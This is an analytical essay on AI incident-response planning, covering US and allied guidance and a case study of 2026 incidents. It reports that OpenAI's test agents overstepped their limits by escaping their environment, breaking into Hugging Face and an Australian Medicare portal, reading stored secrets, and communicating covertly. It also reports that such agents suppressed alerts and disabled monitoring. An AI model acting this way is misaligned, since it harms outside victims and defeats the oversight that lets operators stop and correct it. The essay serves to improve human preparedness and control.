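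According to the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. A "near-miss" has roughly its usual meaning, but the risk of an incident must have been reasonably foreseeable or imminent. The system causes a control incident, rather than being the target as in an ordinary computer incident. The Saturday-night alarm fits the definition of a control incident well, and NIST previously had little guidance for it.

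An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If the agent had connected to the other firm's servers because an outsider hid an instruction in a web page, the action would fall outside this definition, although the other firm would notice no difference. The distinction helps investigators looking for a cause, but the engineer can't know at 23:40 which case she has, so her plan should give the same first steps for both.

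The agencies group the practices into preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For preparation, they recommend scoring incidents by severity, running drills and setting up channels through which people can report problems to the company. The engineer could use a severity score to decide whether to wake the duty executive, as she might if an agent enters another company's computers, or leave a note for Monday, as she might if it opens an internal file it didn't need. The other company could reach her through a reporting channel if somebody answers it at weekends. The practices are voluntary, so each developer can decide whether to hold drills and how often.

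The agencies also want independent outside auditors and evaluators to assess how a company controls and monitors its agents and detects incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These assessments are useful, but unless auditors watch a drill, they could approve a good alarm without learning that the engineer thinks she needs permission to act on it.

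The agencies say senior leaders should allow training, evaluation or deployment to start or resume only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. After an incident, the company should first confirm that its safeguards work, then record the decision to restart and the remaining risk it has accepted, and write an after-action report. The agencies also want companies to set policies in advance for shutting agents down, and to automate some shutdowns. This makes it easier to stop than to restart, which is useful in an emergency, when executives may be asleep. One weakness is that a single risk assessment can cover several runs, so leaders might approve a batch of tests in June and never consider the one that goes wrong in November.

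Three of the ten practices concern reporting. A developer should tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those whose systems it used only to reach its final target, and share timelines with their responders. It should notify government as the law requires, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to offices at NIST and the NSA. It should also inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The definitions are much broader than those in the state laws, so the authorities could learn about the Saturday-night alarm if the company chose to tell them.

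TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the practices for mainly addressing the companies that train and test agents. Its author, the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga, points out that none of the outside organisations affected by recent incidents was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Mitiga sells security services, but the criticism is fair. The other firm in the Saturday-night case needs to know whom to call and which of its own records to keep, and it is unlikely to look for this in a guide for AI laboratories.

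The practices may still acquire some legal force. Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review article, expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. State laws may also give them force. California and New York require a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards and industry best practices, and can fine a large developer for breaking that framework. A company that responded to the October practices by promising quarterly drills would have to hold them, though the threat of a fine may discourage it from promising any.

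### Governments' own preparations

The October practices are partly a result of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. *AI Incident Response* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's instruction to build AI incident response into existing doctrine and best practices for both public and private organisations. The plan told NIST to work with industry on standards and on technical capabilities for response teams, such as "fly-away kits" of equipment that a team can take to the scene. The first ten practices came 15 months after the plan. They are for developers and contain little guidance for a state emergency manager handling an AI incident.

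MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, for AI. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that could cause harm. The road map follows a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that agent failures might unfold faster than people can react. If they are right, a plan that requires a phone call before anyone can stop an agent would fail even if everyone answered promptly.

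ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants discussed tabletop exercises involving agent failures. NIST now says tabletop exercises "could" help a planned group of specialists find gaps. Such exercises can be short. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) describes a 60-minute role play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

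More than 50 AI experts from government and industry took part in CISA's first exercise on cyber incidents in AI systems, held at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, SecurityWeek reports. CISA wanted to assess how participants responded and to find opportunities for sharing information about such incidents. The exercise defined an incident as an event that endangered the AI system itself, systems it enabled or created, or information stored on any of them. This definition leaves out an unrelated company's servers, so the participants may not have considered what to do if an AI system broke into them.

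Japan's AI safety institute has written its own guidance, which assumes that incidents are inevitable. The institute argues that existing frameworks such as NIST's don't deal adequately with systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. Responders who can't tell how far a fault extends may switch off far more than they need to, and overreacting also does harm, particularly if hospitals or banks depend on the system. The institute proposes better visibility and better means of containment, but these have to be in place before the incident. Until they are, switching off too much may be safer than switching off too little.

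### Who would lead in a national AI emergency

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue for comprehensive emergency protocols. These would cover situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A company that had lost control of its model could hardly be left to manage the response alone.

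The state laws specify which agency receives a company's report. California and Illinois chose their emergency-management agencies, which already coordinate the response to other disasters. New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which has long experience examining companies but much less running an emergency. The AI statutes in California and New York don't appoint anyone to direct the public response.

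Which federal agency would lead the response probably depends on the kind of harm. A 2016 presidential directive on major cyberattacks made the FBI responsible for investigating and the Department of Homeland Security responsible for helping victims. That arrangement would suit an incident in which an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the Department of Health and Human Services would lead on public health and the FBI would again investigate. Both agencies would need the AI developer's help, and neither the state laws nor the October practices specify who would direct the others if one model caused several kinds of harm at once. After Hurricane Katrina, having two federal officials with overlapping posts caused confusion.

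Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. American agencies would have to look for a similar power in other laws. But national governments in the EU run the police, hospitals and power grids that would deal with the consequences of an incident, so a Commission order would be only part of the response.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a single government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate, and could then obtain the information it needs to find the cause. Naming one agency is much clearer than requiring developers to tell whichever authority seems appropriate. The agency would still need someone to answer calls at night, and it would have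 to practise with the companies to learn whom to call at each one.

### Whether exercises should be compulsory

Legislators seem to prefer reporting duties. A US Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Reports are easy to require and count, but they arrive after the response has begun. An exercise can find faults before an incident, including faults in the reporting process. For example, a developer may miss a 24-hour deadline because its staff have never practiced writing a report on a weekend.

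Voluntary exercises tend to lapse when people are busy, and AI developers are extremely busy. Compulsory exercises can also lapse, as they did at US prosecutors' offices, so a law requiring them would need to be enforced by an inspector, as the nuclear rules are.

Cost is a large company's weakest objection to running exercises. If 25 people spend a day on a tabletop exercise at $1,500 each, and planning and evaluation bring the total to $100,000, the exercise costs 0.02% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large under these laws. A full-scale exercise that interrupted model training could cost far more, though a company could practise most of the response on a test system.

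A more serious objection is that exercises could become box-ticking. Critics already say this about the exercises around American nuclear plants, and a regulator who has never run a frontier laboratory may not notice that a company has chosen an easy scenario. Regulators could set the scenario themselves, but AI systems change so quickly that a scenario written into law in 2026 might be nearly useless by 2028.

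Companies also reasonably worry that intruders or plaintiffs could get hold of a written account of their weaknesses. Green advises companies to have their lawyers direct incident investigations and after-action reports, where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. This is normal advice, but following it can keep findings from the people who have to act on them. A law could reduce the problem by exempting exercise reports from public records requests, as California does with incident reports.

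The objections are much weaker against small drills than against large exercises. A state could require a developer to hold an unannounced night-time call-out every quarter, with an outsider recording how long it took to reach someone who could stop a model. Such a drill would be cheap, hard to fake and unlikely to help an intruder. Legislators have less basis for prescribing a full-scale AI exercise, because nobody has yet shown what a good one involves.

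## How response arrangements performed in the AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI's responders received three alarms similar to the one in the Saturday-night case, on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July 2026. Between the second and third alarms, AI agents that the company was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents had done this until a week later.

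Hugging Face published an account of its response on 16 July, before it knew who the attacker was. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives the dates, and often the times, of its own response. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune describes their report as focusing on how the agents worked together. OpenAI is therefore the main source on what its staff did.

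### Hugging Face's weekend

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The alert came from software that uses a language model to sort security signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and informed the police. The company told the public on Thursday 16 July, while still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

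One of the repairs Hugging Face lists is better alerting, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". It doesn't say that anyone missed an alert that weekend, but it would have had little reason to mention weekend paging that already worked well, so the paging was probably too slow. If so, an unannounced call-out drill on a Saturday could have revealed the problem with a few phone calls. But if the software produced no clear signal until Monday, the fault was in detection and a drill wouldn't have helped.

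The responders also had trouble using AI models to find out what the intruder had done. They first asked leading commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, later told a conference in Helsinki that the company had tried several models, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

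Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. With AI help, the team did in hours what would usually take days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and vet such a model before an incident.

This advice belongs in the part of a plan that lists resources. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed the gap, but a functional exercise with a realistic log would have exposed it in the first hour. The providers are partly responsible too. They can't switch off their safeguards for anybody who claims to be responding to an attack, but they could approve known responders who apply before an incident.

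### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff noticed at least three early signals before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent communicating with others in a way nobody had intended, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account of that month describes no action |
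| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity in the research network, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | An internal server had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw they had found; evaluations restarted on 7 July |

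Detection worked on 27 June. The tool raised an alert, and the people who investigated it correctly identified the evaluation responsible. They also found that its agents were exchanging messages through an internal server. If there was a failure, it was the decision to let the evaluation continue.

The on-call staff can fairly be defended, because a cybersecurity evaluation is supposed to make agents behave like hackers, so hacking-like behaviour during one may not look alarming. A written threshold would have helped them more than better judgement. For instance, the plan could have required them to stop any test whose agents interfered with a system outside that test, and to find out why afterwards. A needless stop would probably have done little harm, since an evaluation can usually be repeated.

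OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff decided as they did, or say whether they had the authority to stop the evaluation themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the staff needed more authority, or already had enough but saw no danger and needed training or a clearer threshold.

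By the usual standards of computer security, OpenAI handled the 5 July incident well. Responders opened a security incident, took the server offline the same day and preserved its contents for investigation. The next day they told the software's maker about the flaw. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't realise at that point that the agents had been communicating, or what this meant, although responders had discovered the communication eight days earlier.

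Somebody at OpenAI therefore knew an important fact that the people in charge did not, which suggests that staff did not adequately escalate the alert to senior managers on 27 June. A plan owner who treated the alert as a near miss might have written it up during the following week and sent the report to the same leaders, who would then have had it on 5 July. This is an inference, but doing so would have required only a short report and someone responsible for circulating it.

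Evaluations restarted on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the outside internet again. OpenAI hasn't said who approved the restart or what conditions had to be met first. The responders had fixed the flaw they knew about, but the agents soon found another that nobody knew about and no exercise could have revealed. A stricter rule on restarting might still have prevented the attack. If someone had been required to explain why the agents had seized the server, as well as how, the evaluations would probably have stayed off for longer than two days.

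Stopping the tests on 27 June, or keeping them stopped after 5 July, would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face that weekend, but the test environment would still have been insecure. OpenAI had failed at prevention by switching off the safeguards that its public models have and relying on barriers that the agents could get through, so the same thing could have happened in August.

### From the alert of 19 July to the last checkpoint

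After learning of Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have suspected that the attack came from OpenAI itself. Hugging Face had described the attacker as a system of autonomous agents, apparently built on software for security research. OpenAI had been running agents of that kind, and twelve days earlier it had found that some of them had taken control of one of its servers.

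The resemblance is much easier to see in hindsight. The people who contact suppliers after a breach may well not have heard about the 5 July incident. A tabletop exercise could train them to look for the connection. The facilitator would only need to announce that AI agents had attacked a company everyone uses, and see whether anybody asked if the agents could be their own organisation's.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its next alert at 12:03 Universal Time on 19 July, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based. Responders began to stop the evaluations at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents had taken control of more of OpenAI's systems. According to the company's timeline, at 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't say when a person first looked at the alert, so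 the delay could have come from slow paging, a difficult investigation or uncertainty about who could order a stop.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Within hours, the two teams, which had been working separately, realized they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI informed the public the next day.

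If the two security teams had compared evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner and prevented the damage to OpenAI on 19 July. This depends on whether Hugging Face had found the server's name by then, which neither company says.

Shutting everything down took longer:

- On 20 July OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running at all
- By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models behind the attack
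- On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it
- On 29 July it found one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from that family, still in light use, and shut it down

The last step suggests that OpenAI had no complete, current list of where its models were running. In late 2025 it had told the Future of Life Institute that it could quickly withdraw a model everywhere. That may be true for its public products, but research models are harder to track because staff can copy, modify and rename them. A simple drill would be to pick a research model at random, ask the team to stop every copy of it, and then search for any they had missed.

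OpenAI is now building tools that find and halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task. This implies that responders in July had no single reliable way to stop everything at once.

### A plan that covered the wrong kinds of incident

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Its report describes a "whole-of-company response" in which teams regularly updated executives and worked with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. The report doesn't specify when OpenAI activated the plan or who commanded the response.

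The most likely reading is that the responders followed established security procedures for the technical work and partly improvised the rest. The evidence is in what OpenAI is now adding to the plan:

- Levels of severity for misbehaviour by a model, with the response that each requires
- A route by which warnings from employees or monitoring software reach the right people
- A more specific list of the teams that must take part
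- Clearer rules on who decides to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart

OpenAI says that what its agents do doesn't always fit the traditional categories of a safety incident or a security incident. The company's response plan presumably worked for the incidents its planners had in mind and had fallen behind what the models could do by 2026. An exercise in which the company's own agents attacked someone else might have shown this earlier, but the planners would first have had to think such an attack plausible.

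The new alert procedures are more impressive. Software now monitors the models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person is allowed to end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

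The new rule would have stopped the 27 June evaluation unless somebody showed that it was safe. The evaluation continued that day because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. If the new timetable had applied on 19 July, and staff had needed the full hour, they would have paused the evaluations at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents were reading the stored secrets. That calculation is generous to OpenAI because the timetable belongs to a different monitoring system from the one that raised the alert, and the 30-minute figure is a goal rather than a measured time.

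OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but an alert did reach OpenAI's staff two weeks before the break-in, and they let the evaluation continue. Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (quoted in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A response plan that starts with an alert should therefore also specify how staff would notice that an alert was missing.

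None of the four additions to the plan is an exercise. OpenAI intends to attack its own research environment regularly with automated tools, which will test the barriers and alarms but not whether the person who wakes at five on a Sunday ends an expensive experiment or looks for somebody to ask. The company told Curi in October that it holds preparedness exercises, so it may already practise that decision.

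### 83 days before Australia heard

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated the access to 18 June, while government documents put it early on 19 June, Australian time.

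The government released the documents to parliament on 23 November, and they show how the time was spent. The table follows the chronology in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Stage | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has recorded the incident | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI has recorded it but not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
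| OpenAI's email waits for someone to read it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The news travels from the agency concerned to the prime minister's office | 11 to about 19 September | About eight days |

The first stage was a failure of detection, so no response plan could start. OpenAI found the incident only after the attack on Hugging Face, when it looked back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

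The 29 days were part of the response, and they are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have spent some of them working out what the agent had done, and it had many incidents to sort through because the same review covered all its agents. But a company can tell a victim that something has happened before it knows the details, as Hugging Face did with its users in July.

Unclear ownership seems to be a large part of the problem. The technical report of 26 August promised clearer rules on who decides to notify outsiders. By then the Medicare incident had been in the company's records for at least two weeks, and another 15 days passed before anyone wrote to Australia. On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and the incident didn't come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. Either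 Altman knew and didn't mention it, or nobody had told him. The second would be another failure to escalate the incident, and a simple one to prevent, because companies routinely brief executives before they meet ministers.

OpenAI eventually emailed five paragraphs about a "security vulnerability" to an address where the public can report flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day. The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, and they read it on Friday afternoon. They began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, so staff who could have dealt with the email were on duty when it arrived.

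One phone call would have avoided this. OpenAI can't keep a current number for every organisation in the world, but it could keep one for each country's national cybersecurity authority, which would know whom to contact. The wording probably didn't help either, because an agency that receives tips about vulnerabilities every week may not realise from it that an intruder has already been inside. According to Antena 3, OpenAI's staff had used AI to write parts of the email. That caused some amusement, but it mattered far less than where they sent the email.

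The Australian side was also slow. News of the email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute. An agency has good reason to check a stranger's claim before alarming the prime minister, but the coordinator and the institute could have helped check it and should have heard before he did. A drill in which a colleague sent a convincing report to the public inbox on a Thursday night would have measured most of this delay.

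The prime minister's office heard of the intrusion 92 days after it happened. It would have heard about 37 days sooner if OpenAI had called the right number on 12 August and the agency had passed the news on within a day. Nearly all of the other 55 days of delay arose because nobody was watching the agent.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company's response had not been good enough and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. The government held a rapid review and has accepted all of its recommendations, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and model misbehaviour immediately and allow a new regulator to penalise them.

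OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report intrusions by their agents. The companies now decide themselves whether to disclose such intrusions. A legal duty would give somebody at each company a reason to act within days. But the deadline would presumably run from when the company discovered the intrusion, so a developer that watched its agents less closely would have less to report.

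### What governments and the public heard

Other governments besides Australia's were also waiting for information. After the attack on Hugging Face, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI in a letter whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI met the European reporting deadlines.

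On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. No court has ruled on these allegations, but on this point they go little further than OpenAI's own report, which describes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

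The two accounts differ more on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says it investigated after its own alert on Sunday 19 July, and that the investigation led it to contact Hugging Face. The second version reflects better on OpenAI's monitoring, but the alert concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's systems that day, and nothing in the report suggests that the monitoring had noticed the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier.

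According to Xinhua, the state also says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. Some of the incidents may have harmed nobody, so the gap alone doesn't show that the company hid anything serious. It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI told every organisation that its agents had affected, which the totals don't show.

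*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

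He has a point about prevention, since no developer has shown that it can reliably keep capable agents within their limits. His argument is a weaker defence of the response, because other companies' difficulties don't explain why an evaluation kept running after the alert of 27 June or why an email to Australia took a month.

The lawsuit could produce the evidence missing from the published accounts. If it goes to trial, lawyers could ask the on-call staff what they thought they were allowed to do on 27 June, and ask the leaders what they knew when the evaluations restarted on 7 July. But the lawsuit could also make OpenAI's next incident report less informative. The $2,500 the state is seeking for each violation is trivial for OpenAI, but the state also wants the profits from the alleged violations. That gives the company a strong reason to let its lawyers decide how much to admit.

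## Which emergency-planning lessons carry over to AI, with a worked exercise

Several of OpenAI's difficulties in 2026 would have been familiar to the people who reviewed the US Justice Department's WMD plans in 2010. That is some reason to think AI developers can borrow from emergency planning, but resemblances are easy to find after the event. The argument for borrowing runs as follows:

1. Severe incidents are too rare for an organisation to learn from routine work how to handle them.
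2. The response needs people from several organisations, who can't give each other orders.
3. People are slow to use authority that they have never practised using.
4. Therefore an AI developer needs a plan owner, a current plan and exercises.

### Testing the argument

AI developers can reply that they get plenty of practice from frequent small incidents, and they do get more than any hospital gets with nerve agent. California says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. Companies also restrict products that misbehave. For example, Google paused Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

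Staff learn from small incidents how to notice an alarm, page a colleague and trace the cause, so a developer may not need many exercises for those tasks. But small incidents give them little practice at phoning a victim or writing off an expensive experiment, and can get them into the habit of dismissing alarms. If a company had 200 alarms a year and only one was serious, an engineer who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.5% of the time.

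Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises that replay past incidents and near misses. A facilitator could take last month's false alarm, change one fact so that the danger is real, and see whether anyone behaves differently. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works, but it takes little effort, and participants can't easily dismiss the scenario as far-fetched. Frequent small incidents reduce the need for exercises, but they strengthen the case for a plan owner because somebody has to collect the near misses.

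The claim that a response involves several organisations has better support. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour tabletop exercise at RAND, in which participants played members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. To find out which was responsible, they would have needed experts who mostly work at AI companies, and information from the owners of the affected networks.

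European officials had a similar problem during exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that each exercise had 15 to 20 senior officials act as a cabinet in a scenario where criminals exploited a government-backed AI model. The officials couldn't judge the model's risks independently, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them.

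The organisers of both sets of exercises wrote scenarios that no government could handle alone, which partly determined this result. The attacks on Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal are better evidence because nobody designed them to make a point. However, many incidents never spread beyond the company, and an ordinary security plan is enough for those.

There is weaker evidence that people are slow to use authority they haven't practised using. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its evaluations on 19 July, but it hasn't said why. The European officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold for one, and a written threshold might have helped them more than practice. The American participants also wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis. Chatham House thinks that improvising everything would probably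 take too long in an AI crisis, which is plausible, but none of these sources compares people who had practised with people who hadn't. A developer that can do only one thing this month should put the engineer's permission in writing and rehearse it later.

The case for having an owner and a current plan is therefore stronger than the case for holding exercises. The case for exercises also depends on whether they improve a real response, which most studies haven't measured. Small drills take so little time and effort that they are worth holding anyway, but a large exercise needs a better justification, such as testing a decision that never comes up in daily work.

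Prevention probably deserves most of the money. Even Zhang and colleagues, whose paper is about emergency preparedness, say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. A night-time call-out drill is still worth running, because it takes almost nothing away from prevention and because prevention can fail, as the barriers around OpenAI's agents did repeatedly in 2026.

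### What has to change for AI

WMD plans assume an enemy, but when In-Q-Tel analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, it found that 95% involved no attacker. That share may have changed since then, but an accident at a chemical plant is often a closer comparison to an AI incident than a terrorist attack is.

WMD planning carries over most directly when someone uses an AI model to help make a weapon. In the biological scenario of RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance and early warning, which health agencies need for any outbreak. The developer would have a fairly small role, with tasks such as closing accounts and giving investigators the records. The developer should join the health agencies' exercises instead of inventing its own.

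If the danger comes from the developer's own system, the plan's owner needs authority over the research division, because the agents run there. The incident commander should be someone whose experiment is not at stake. Responders also need a copy of the plan and a communication channel that the agents can't read or alter. Some exercises should begin with an unknown attacker that turns out to be the company's own agent.

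Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends different responses depending on whether a system is working against its operators. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers that act automatically and are quick to reset, like a stock-market trading halt or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. For an AI that resists control, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity. He warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger.

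The distinction makes sense, but his framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident, and an engineer at 23:40 can't tell which kind of incident she is dealing with. The safest rule is probably to stop the agent as if the incident were an accident, and not restart it until someone has ruled out the worse possibility.

AI incidents can also move too fast for any rota of executives to keep up. If an agent took one action every two seconds, it would take 450 actions in 15 minutes, and a thousand such agents would take 450,000. People therefore have to agree beforehand on conditions that stop a test automatically. The plan's owner would negotiate these conditions with the researchers and count the false stops, since researchers who lose a harmless experiment every week will look for a way to switch the mechanism off. The company also has to test the automatic stop on real machines.

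Stopping an AI system is much faster than understanding why it went wrong, which In-Q-Tel notes can take weeks. In-Q-Tel recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment that says what to do with the system in the meantime. If the system were stopped on a Saturday, a hospital that relies on it would need to know that day what to use instead on Monday.

A developer investigating its own model has the best evidence and the strongest reasons to interpret it favorably. In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that the developer spend the first six hours preserving logs and recording what happened without interpreting it. Over the rest of the first day, it would write a preliminary report that includes any disagreements among its staff, while an independent evaluator with access to the evidence checks its account. On the second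 day, officials would decide what to do, and technical experts would only advise them.

Xiyue presents this as an early proposal and asks for criticism. Separating diagnosis from decision is sensible, but the timetable is too slow for a victim. Some outsiders wouldn't be warned until the second day, when an attack may have been over for hours. The company should warn an affected firm at once, and the evaluator can argue about causes later. An outside expert also can't start work on a Saturday night without a contract and an account on the company's systems. Zhang and colleagues suggest vetting these experts in advance, and the plan's owner should have at least one of them log in during an exercise.

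Responders who rely on AI to read logs may find that the model refuses to help, as happened to Hugging Face, or that it belongs to the same family as the model under suspicion. The backup model in the plan should therefore come from another developer, and somebody should test it on a realistic log after each update. The team could also do one functional exercise without AI to learn how much slower their response would be.

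Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't recall them. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) lists responses of increasing severity for a model that customers reach through the developer's service: blocking users, limiting how often they can use the model, switching off features, restricting its uses, and withdrawing it. Few of these, if any, work on a copy that someone has downloaded. Halfway through, the European exercises added a downloadable model with few safeguards and abilities equivalent to the first model's, and the governments lost the leverage they had had over the first developer.

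The plan for a model with public weights therefore has to deal mostly with whom to warn and what to tell them. Shamir and colleagues report that specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations seemed more useful than broad warnings or silence. The exercise should be a tabletop with some of those organisations, and it has to happen before the release. The plan's owner should also sign off on the release, since a fault she finds a week later may be impossible to contain.

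Finally, new models quickly make a plan out of date. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that a vulnerability discovered today may not matter in a few months, because the models and the ways people use them will have changed. A company that begins testing a new model every three months but reviews its plan once a year will have tested three models before anyone checks whether the plan fits them. The review should come before each new model, and it can be short. The owner needs to know whether the stop command still works on the new model and whether the model can do anything the plan doesn't cover. The eight-year cycle of scenarios used by American nuclear plants would be far too slow.

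### An exercise for a Saturday afternoon

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set clear escalation procedures and exercise them regularly. The agenda by Gekker and colleagues, which draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, ranks response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. That seems about right, because they are cheap but can't make up for poor prevention. The agenda discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

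Gekker and colleagues propose tabletop and operational exercises that clarify who has authority to decide. Their examples are model theft, hostile inputs and a compromised training process, and the developer is the victim in each. Participants in the RAND exercises played ministers. None of these exercises would show whether an engineer at an AI company can stop the company's own agent from harming someone else.

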